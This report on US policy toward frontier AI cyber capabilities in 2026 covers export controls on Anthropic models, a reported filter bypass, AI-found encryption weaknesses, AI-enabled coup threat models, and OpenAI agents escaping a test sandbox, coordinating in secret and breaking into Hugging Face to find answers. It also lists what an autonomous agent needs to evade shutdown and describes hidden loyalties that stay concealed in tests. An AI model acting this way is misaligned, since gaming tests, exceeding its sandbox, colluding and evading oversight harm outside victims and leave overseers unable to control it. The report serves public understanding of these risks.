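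The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, which gives it a second reason to want early access. The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality and use, but leaves officials and developers to write them. It does not settle whether those rules would let the agency keep a vulnerability secret after finding it with a developer's model, which is one of the most important questions for outsiders.

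Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its review section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The lawyers Austin and Barsky suggest in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) that this clause responds to fears that federal review would become a de facto approval system. They still expect customers and policymakers to press developers to take part.

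Much of the order concerns defence. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps civilian organisations protect their networks, to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, which could include the covered models where appropriate. Glasswing reached most organisations of this kind only through their suppliers. The order provides no new money. It directs the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds to spare, and makes all its measures subject to available appropriations.

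### What officials had carried out by the autumn

The order gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. They announced it on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. AI companies, banks, utilities and open-source developers were to share what they found to avoid scanning for the same flaws. A White House official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would then rank the confirmed flaws and fix them (Hadas Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House would not name the participating companies.

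In August CISA and the Treasury put the software into use. It collects reports, checks them and removes duplicates before they enter CISA's existing system for coordinating disclosure (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). This should help the overstretched maintainers of open-source software, though it does not produce patches. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

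Officials described the finished review framework to a handful of companies at the White House on August 4 and said they would not publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with the meeting, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, officials keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and the company's own staff may have only limited access.

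If the reports are right, that last provision is a real check on holders. A company can use an unreleased model internally for months without any customer or regulator knowing what it can do, and the review would limit this at least for a few weeks. However, open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. The administration worries most about Chinese open-weight models, but it could hardly expect 30 days of exclusive access from a developer in Beijing that has no obligation to provide it.

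Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported a concern that companies that missed the briefing may stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

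The Commerce Department manages the reviews and by October had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The department's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told reporters that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some observers hoped this would bring the centre more influence and money. Others feared that political appointees would alter or suppress its results, which outsiders could not detect without published reports.

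### The export directive of June 12

Officials had a much stronger power than voluntary review, and they used it ten days after Trump signed the order. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a more limited group. Fable 5's filters send requests about cybersecurity and a few other dangerous subjects to an older, weaker model, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards. A person who got around Fable's filters could therefore use at least some of the abilities Anthropic meant to restrict.

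According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Amazon told senior White House officials on June 12 that it had found such a bypass. Amazon's cloud division was one of the first Glasswing partners. The Commerce Department then directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the company had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

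Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. American rules may treat giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office as an export. These rules are hard to apply to an AI model because many people use it through other companies' sales software or programming tools, which send requests to the model automatically. Anthropic could not sort all these users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

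The June 2 order's denial that it was creating a licensing system did not prevent any of this, because the denial covers only the order's own review section and a later clause preserves every power that departments already hold by law. Commerce could therefore require its permission for access, which is very close to licensing, while the administration still described its review system as voluntary.

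On June 26 the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter described in Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

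Anthropic got its models back but lost some of its independence. The June 2 order had only invited companies to cooperate before a release. Eighteen days of export controls led Anthropic to commit to cooperating on later models too, and officials could enforce that commitment by shutting the product down again.

OpenAI restricted its next model without a government directive. On June 26 it announced that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration approved would get GPT-5.6 Sol at first. OpenAI objected publicly, calling the arrangement temporary and saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It still complied, two weeks after a competitor's best products had become unavailable. The officials who chose its customers had no published criteria, since the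 framework did not yet exist. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was the model OpenAI offered to ordinary customers.

### Allies who depend on American models

The directive applied equally to friendly and hostile countries, so a British hospital's security engineer lost access on the same terms as a Chinese intelligence officer. When officials began to restore access to Mythos 5, they started with a small group of American cybersecurity firms, Sobhan reports, so defenders in allied countries had to wait longer. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Britain was cut off in a similar way in 1946, when an American law ended its access to the atomic research it had joined during the war.

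Unlike an American outsider, an ally in this position can pay for a model, build it into its defences and still lose it overnight because of a dispute between a foreign company and a foreign government. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by choosing Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. An ally therefore has to choose between a stronger tool that Washington can withdraw and a weaker one that the ally controls. Keeping both would cost more but is probably sensible for a hospital system or a power grid.

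The damage in June seems to have been modest. Older Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The damage would have been worse if attackers had had an equivalent model while allied defenders had no access. Now that an open-weight model can build exploits, a similar ban would leave foreign defenders more exposed than the June one did.

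### The dispute over whether restriction protects the public

The administration's case begins with what the models can do. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee describes systems that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations with minimal human input. According to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, officials fear that criminals and hostile states will use such models to attack hospitals, banks and energy networks. Officials were particularly concerned about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models with nuclear weapons.

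The Fable episode gives this case some support. Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough for a public release, and another company reported a way around them three days later. A developer competing for customers has reasons to be optimistic about its own filters, so somebody outside the company should be able to overrule it. Intelligence agencies may also know of planned attacks that no company can see.

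But nationality was a poor indicator of who was dangerous. The bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and nearly all the foreigners the ban covered had no interest in hacking anyone. A directive to repair the filter within a set time, or to block cybersecurity requests in the meantime, would have addressed the risk officials described much more directly.

The Stimson Center objects more broadly that export controls, limited releases and strict filters let a few companies and agencies decide who may use AI and what answers users receive. One of its examples is a filter in Anthropic's Fable 5. If a request looked like an attempt to train another model on Fable's answers, the user got a weaker model's response without being told. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible on June 11. The episode was small, but users could not have known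 about the filter unless the company told them.

The Center also claims that restriction takes money and attention away from resilience, meaning systems that can withstand attack no matter who has the best model. It wants faster patching, more money where repairs are lagging, and tools that recognise intruders by their behaviour even when the flaw they used is unknown. These measures would still work after foreign companies, which American officials cannot review, had caught up.

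The evidence for neglect is strong. The administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the agency that its own order made responsible for helping hospitals and utilities. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was also missing from the government's new AI task force in the autumn. It is less clear that restriction caused the neglect. Reviewing a few models a year is cheap, so a government could do that and pay for repairs as well. The Center's first argument is stronger, because in June officials gained a power over companies and foreign users that no published rule limits.

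### The Super Intelligence Force and the company accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to supervise the work. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, which implies that it isn't legally binding.

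The administration then gathered its AI work under a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson. An incident at Anthropic prompted the Force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

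The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period should end around February 12, 2027. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force instead commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. Michael is to build a system through which companies give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and work with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

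Kupor argues for waiting because fixed legislation would soon be out of date and could have unintended effects. He and other officials also believe that audits and reports to company boards carry legal force of their own, because securities law applies to what companies tell their investors. Curi reports that the administration is divided over how far to go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight. Michael, who is building the reporting system and is one of the officials who will recommend a policy, worries that regulation would slow development, as does the investor David Sacks.

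Securities law protects investors, whose interests may differ from those of people a model could harm. A company might accurately describe a dangerous capability to its shareholders and still have no duty to restrict it or warn a water utility.

On December 3 the Force met the six companies and set dates for the accord:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
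| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the planned controls should keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They are a response to incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Such controls would do much less to stop an attack ordered by a company's leaders or the government. At the meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the AI companies' recent discoveries in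 cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

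## The encryption weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

On December 2, US officials announced the discovery of unpublished ways to attack encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI found them while testing unreleased models.

### What a weakness in the mathematics endangers

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital signature to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. The two then agree on a secret key and use it to scramble everything they send each other. An attacker who worked out the key could read the customer's account details, and one who could forge signatures could pose as the bank. Forgers could also create fake digital passports and driving licences that pass every check, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

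Many of these methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but would take impractically long to recover them from the product. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut to solving such a problem.

Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in several well-known cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented a sound method incorrectly. They could fix these flaws without replacing the method. A mathematical shortcut for breaking a method endangers everyone who uses it, even if their software has no mistakes. The only full repair is to replace the method, which means changing both ends of every connection. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives one reason this can take years: many applications and devices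 come with their own copy of the cryptography, and organisations must update each copy separately. Some equipment, as Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, has its cryptography built in for its whole working life, so its owner may have to buy a new machine.

### The July results on HAWK and AES

In July Anthropic published two attacks it had developed with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computers are still under development, but powerful ones could break most signature schemes in use. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review.

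HAWK depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether it could be found in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The attack took about 60 hours to develop and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

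The attack roughly halves the effective length of a HAWK key. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work of recovering the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key sizes would have restored the original security but removed much of HAWK's appeal. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on July 29. No system in use depended on it.

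The other attack concerned AES, a standard cipher since 2001. The most common form scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack shortened versions to learn how large the safety margin is. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack poses no practical threat, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ (a 32-digit number) messages of the attacker's choosing. The model developed the method in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

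Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the HAWK result was much more important than the AES one. It came with code that anyone could run, and it attacked a scheme with a real chance of becoming a standard. Green considered the AES attack a small improvement on work from 2013. The HAWK attack also needed no fundamentally new mathematics; the model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had.

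Green worries less about ciphers like AES, which are deliberately messy and hard to untangle, than about public-key methods such as RSA. Public-key methods let strangers agree on a key or check a signature, and they rely on a handful of structured mathematical problems that too few people have studied. The weaknesses disclosed in December are probably in these methods, since the remedy officials recommend mainly replaces them.

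Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and published it in July. Publication did little harm because no one had to replace anything. Anthropic also asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness in a system that people relied on, and suggested that universities, governments and companies work out the answer together. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, discussed below, the companies and the government were already privately discussing this possibility over the summer.

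### The published lattice attack in November

In November rumours spread that AI companies were hiding a break in the encryption that protects the internet. On November 16 Anthropic privately sent several academic cryptographers new results on lattices. On November 29 one of its engineers posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers took it as a sign that Anthropic was about to announce a major break, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The engineer had to explain that the group was independent. Its 21 members, who work at universities and companies, advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell.

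Anthropic published the lattice results the next day. The main one is a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice behind two of NIST's new post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, at the sizes in use, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The attack matters because making these standards larger would add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

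CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to continue moving to the standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly.

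Anthropic gave the cryptographers the results two weeks before publishing them, so independent experts could tell the public on the day of publication how much to worry.

### The warnings of December 2 and 3

Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

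The reassurance and the alarm can both be justified. An attack may be too expensive for anyone except a rich state, or may need more development before it works, and the NSA was addressing people whose secrets must last for decades. But the reassurance, worded as "immediate and widespread", would also be accurate if an attacker could already threaten a few targets, and the public could not tell which reading was right.

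Some companies knew more, and nine of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Cloudflare, backed the government's advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed, that the issue was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details. A bank using Cloudflare's services had to act on his statement without those details.

On December 3 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use and was unrelated to the lattice attack. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and told the public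 not to worry about their bank accounts.

NIST responded the same day. According to Biometric Update, the agency reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, but gave no dates.

### What the companies disclosed and withheld

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI published the same statement, which confirmed that the government's warning had referred to their findings. Together with the officials' remarks, it settled some questions and left the most important technical ones open:

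| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately |
| When? | "In recent months"; the exact dates are secret |
| Which methods do they affect? | Some that are in use; the names are secret |
| How do the attacks work? | Secret |
| What would an attack cost, and would it need a quantum computer? | No public answer |
| Do the weaknesses affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
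| Whom did the companies tell first? | The US government |
| When will the companies have replaced the methods in their own systems? | In the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems |

The companies had expected their own replacement work to take several more years. They also promised stronger safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. That promise suggests that keeping the findings secret isn't enough, because someone with access to a capable model might be able to reproduce them.

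### The reported NSA requests and secret reviews

The companies publicly describe close consultation with the government, but press accounts that name no source describe an attempt to restrain them. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report, describes a narrower request that only tightly defined teams do the work, in close coordination with the agency.

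A suspension would stop the companies from adding to their stock. Under the other version, small teams would keep adding to it, fewer people would know the results, and the NSA would probably hear of each new weakness early. The agency had tried to limit outside research on cryptography before, around 1980, when it faced university mathematicians instead of companies.

VandeHei (2026) gives the most detailed account, also without naming sources. In this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could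 steal the work and use it to break encryption.

The fear of theft is plausible regardless of how reliable the sources are. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises the possibility that thieves could take a code-breaking method from a lab. The thieves would still need the computing power to use it, which a state could get much more easily than a criminal gang.

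VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The June executive order described only a voluntary review of up to 30 days. If the report is right, officials have a stronger check on the companies than any published rule gives them, and the public doesn't know which models they stopped or why. VandeHei thinks this oversight "almost certainly" helped Jay Clayton, who supervises the intelligence agencies, become head of the Super Intelligence Force (VandeHei calls it the "Super Intelligence Task Force"). VandeHei, who approves of the arrangement, is the only source for this account, and no document has confirmed it.

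### Does secrecy protect outsiders?

The best argument for secrecy is that replacing a cryptographic method takes a long time. If the companies published their attacks now, every capable attacker would have them while many systems still used the old cryptography. MeriTalk reports that the US government's deadlines for replacing the cryptography in its most important systems are the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. The deadline for its remaining systems is 2035.

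Even the names of the affected methods could help an attacker. When Anthropic first set Mythos Preview to work on AES, the model gave up on the assumption that the known attacks could not be improved. It made progress after a researcher insisted that it look for new ideas. A rival who knows that a shortcut exists, and in which method, has good reason to keep looking. Rivals have already learned from the December announcements that there are shortcuts to find.

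Outsiders cannot check how dangerous the December findings are. Anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack, and CIRG could assess the lattice results, but for these findings the public has only the word of the companies and the agencies. Britain's confirmation adds little independent evidence, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, had warned on November 20 that uncertainty "does real damage", because it could lead people to abandon sound methods. He wants AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

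Organisations should replace all the older public-key methods anyway, so they can follow officials' advice without knowing which one is weak. But the advice doesn't help them much in deciding where to start. A hospital with 500 devices and money to replace 50 this year would want to know which of them use the affected method. The NSA's advice to isolate and monitor whatever cannot be fixed at once is useful, but a small hospital may not have the staff to follow it.

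The companies could reduce this drawback by showing the findings in confidence to outside cryptographers, who could then publish a judgement of how serious the findings are without revealing the method. CIRG already offers advice of this kind. Congress could also act as a check. On November 30 two Democratic members of the House asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and the relevant agencies.

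Keeping the shortcut secret cannot permanently protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Suppose that in 2027 a clinic sends a patient's genetic test over a connection that uses the old encryption, and a foreign intelligence service stores the traffic. If that service learns the shortcut in 2032, it can read the test, even if the clinic changed its encryption in 2028. Delay still helps because some secrets lose their value over time, but genetic data and fingerprints do not. Later discovery of the shortcut is less of a problem for signatures, because an attacker generally needs it while people still trust the old signatures.

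The two separate discoveries also suggest that the secret may not last long. Two companies with models of similar strength found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third developer with a comparable model may well do the same. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October. Nobody has shown that the same lag applies to cryptography, and the discoveries may have needed far more computing power than most developers have. If the lag does apply, others could be able to find such weaknesses in the first half of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish protecting themselves in that period, but most organisations will not have finished.

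Britain drew a calmer conclusion from its briefing. It kept its targets of about 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for the rest, and Whitehouse called the timetable "sufficient", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The two positions may be compatible, because an AI company can change its own systems much faster than a country can. Whitehouse also urged organisations that could move sooner to do so. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The unprotected traffic probably involves much of the old equipment that is hardest to change.

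Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research that produces them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that national borders and a handful of companies cannot contain mathematical discoveries, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them. It also argues that cryptography becomes trusted by surviving attacks, and that defenders should want to find the weaknesses first. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and discloses that interest.

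The argument is strong against a general halt, but it does not settle the dispute over the NSA's reported request. Research by a few companies also produces methods that can be stolen. If China would soon find the same weaknesses anyway, stopping American research would only deprive defenders of the warning. But if China is years behind, a theft from Anthropic or OpenAI could give it the method long before it would have found it. The answer depends on how good the companies' security is and how close their rivals are, and neither is public. Restricting the work to small, well-guarded teams would reduce the risk of theft and still warn defenders, though it would also exclude academics like Peikert who want to check the results.

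By December 6, no public account had described an attack using the weaknesses. Criminals are not expected to be the first to use them, since Whitehouse described the threat as "the domain of national security". Foreign governments therefore have the most to fear, and the NSA, an American agency whose work includes reading their communications, knows about the weaknesses. Its public call to replace the old methods is evidence that it doesn't want to keep them in use, since replacing them would make its own eavesdropping harder. But the companies' joint statement contains no assurance that the agency won't exploit the weaknesses in the meantime. Britain, a close intelligence partner, learned of the discovery through classified channels and publicly agreed with Washington's assessment. Governments without such channels must rely on the public statements alone to decide how urgently to replace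 their encryption.

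## Whether the holders could attack everyone else

No public account describes an AI company deliberately attacking outsiders with its own models. OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, but nobody had ordered them to. How dangerous a deliberate attack would be depends on what the attacker needs besides a strong model.

### How a small group might seize a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, presents the most alarming version of this worry. People who seize power illegally have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out decrees, and some of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this protection in three ways.

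A leader could replace people with AI workers that obey only that leader. A general who wanted to fire on protesters would not need willing soldiers if machines did the shooting. A developer could also build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaved normally in tests but secretly served one person. If the army and the civil service then bought the model, it would serve that person inside both, and it might pass the loyalty on to any successors it helped to train. The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattack that nobody else can match.

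Suppose an army relies heavily on autonomous drones and vehicles, and a disputed election leaves two people claiming to be president. A group uses a strong enough AI model to break into the army's systems, disable some of the machines and take control of others. The group doesn't have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with few troops when the plotters chose their moment well and kept other units from intervening.

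Claude Mythos Preview raised the possibility of a smaller version of this scenario that could happen sooner. A group might not need robot soldiers if it could cut communications or power at the height of a constitutional crisis. The plotters could work inside an AI company, or pressure or infiltrate one. Project Glasswing's head start on repairs helps against such a plot, but Anthropic alone chose who got it.

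### What an attacker would need besides the model

There is good evidence that an attack now needs few human operators. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state, a model did most of the tactical work, though people still chose the targets. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks by themselves, chose their own target as well. A coup would need more human judgement, because the plotters would have to know which systems mattered on the day and what to do once those systems failed.

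A leading company also has plenty of computing power. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a single test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). An attack by several hundred agents would be a small part of such a company's normal workload, so it would be affordable and perhaps easy to hide from colleagues.

Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human direction. It would match a sophisticated criminal group and possibly an intelligence agency. Besides breaking into networks, it would have to do five things:

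- set up and maintain the computers it runs on
- coordinate its many copies
- obtain money and computing power
- avoid detection and shutdown
- improve its methods as defenders respond

A holder could supply the computers and money itself, but investigators would then be more likely to trace the attack back to it. A system without human backers would have to manage all five, so researchers think early versions are unlikely to survive long outside their operators' control.

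In early 2026 the researchers who proposed the term guessed that such systems would become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They assumed that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled about every eight months. In February the UK AI Security Institute estimated a much shorter doubling time. With that figure, the same rough method gives 2027 or 2028. Both forecasts are weak, because success on test tasks may not carry over to networks with alert defenders.

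Armed forces and some operators of industrial equipment keep their most sensitive networks off the internet, which makes them harder to reach. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, got into an isolated plant, but its makers had to tailor it to that plant's equipment. A model with a hidden loyalty would not need to break in, because the customer would install it on the isolated network. There is no public evidence that any model on the Pentagon's classified systems has a hidden loyalty, and buying from eight suppliers limits what one such model could do.

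A company also has no soldiers. The hijacked-drone scenario requires an army that has already handed much of its fighting to machines, but armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people who can refuse an order. A chief executive who disabled a ministry's computers would not control the ministry. A president or a general already commands police or troops, and would need cyberattacks only to hinder opponents for a while. The coup argument is therefore much stronger for a government faction that controls a holder than for a company acting alone.

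Any attacker also needs time before others respond. OpenAI matched Mythos within weeks, so anyone attacked by one company could have turned to the other for help. In June, the US government showed that it could make a company withdraw its models at very short notice. But a holder with a short lead can be tempted to act before it ends. Some Americans in the 1940s urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union for this reason. Rival companies are also a poor check if the attacker is the government that regulates them.

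### Why many security experts are sceptical

The sceptics' best evidence is that past cyberattacks did limited, temporary damage. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually, and the attack did not bring down the government.

Cyberattacks are also hard to aim. In 1988 the Morris Worm, an early program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet and caused far more disruption than its author expected. Plotters who needed to take one ministry offline but keep the national broadcaster working could not rely on a weapon like that.

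The record of AI attacks up to the summer of 2026 also supported the sceptics. Woodward and Rogoyski found that the attacks had relied on familiar weaknesses, and the models that completed the British simulated intrusions had faced no defenders.

These are good reasons to doubt that a company could take over a country with the models of 2026. They are much weaker reasons for outsiders to feel safe, because an attacker does not need troops or lasting control to ruin a competitor, punish a critic or stop a vote count for a day. A six-hour power cut can kill patients in a hospital whose generators fail, even though it will not bring down a government.

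States can cause such disruption more easily than companies can, and foreign outsiders have more reason to fear states. Fear of escalation would probably restrain a government, as it does now. But if attacks become cheap, governments may attack each other's military networks more often. An attack might accidentally reach a system connected to nuclear command, and leaders would have little time to work out whether it was deliberate.

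### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in shows what a holder's models can do to an outsider with a competent security team. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI says it built the main model for internal research and never intended to release it. It had trained that model to be persistent and to work in groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

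From July 8, agents left the test environment and reached the public internet, looking for ways to pass the test without solving it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's testing. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among those 198. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 later joined the attack, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions over four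 and a half days, according to its technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face. They took credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running code in one of these processes. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

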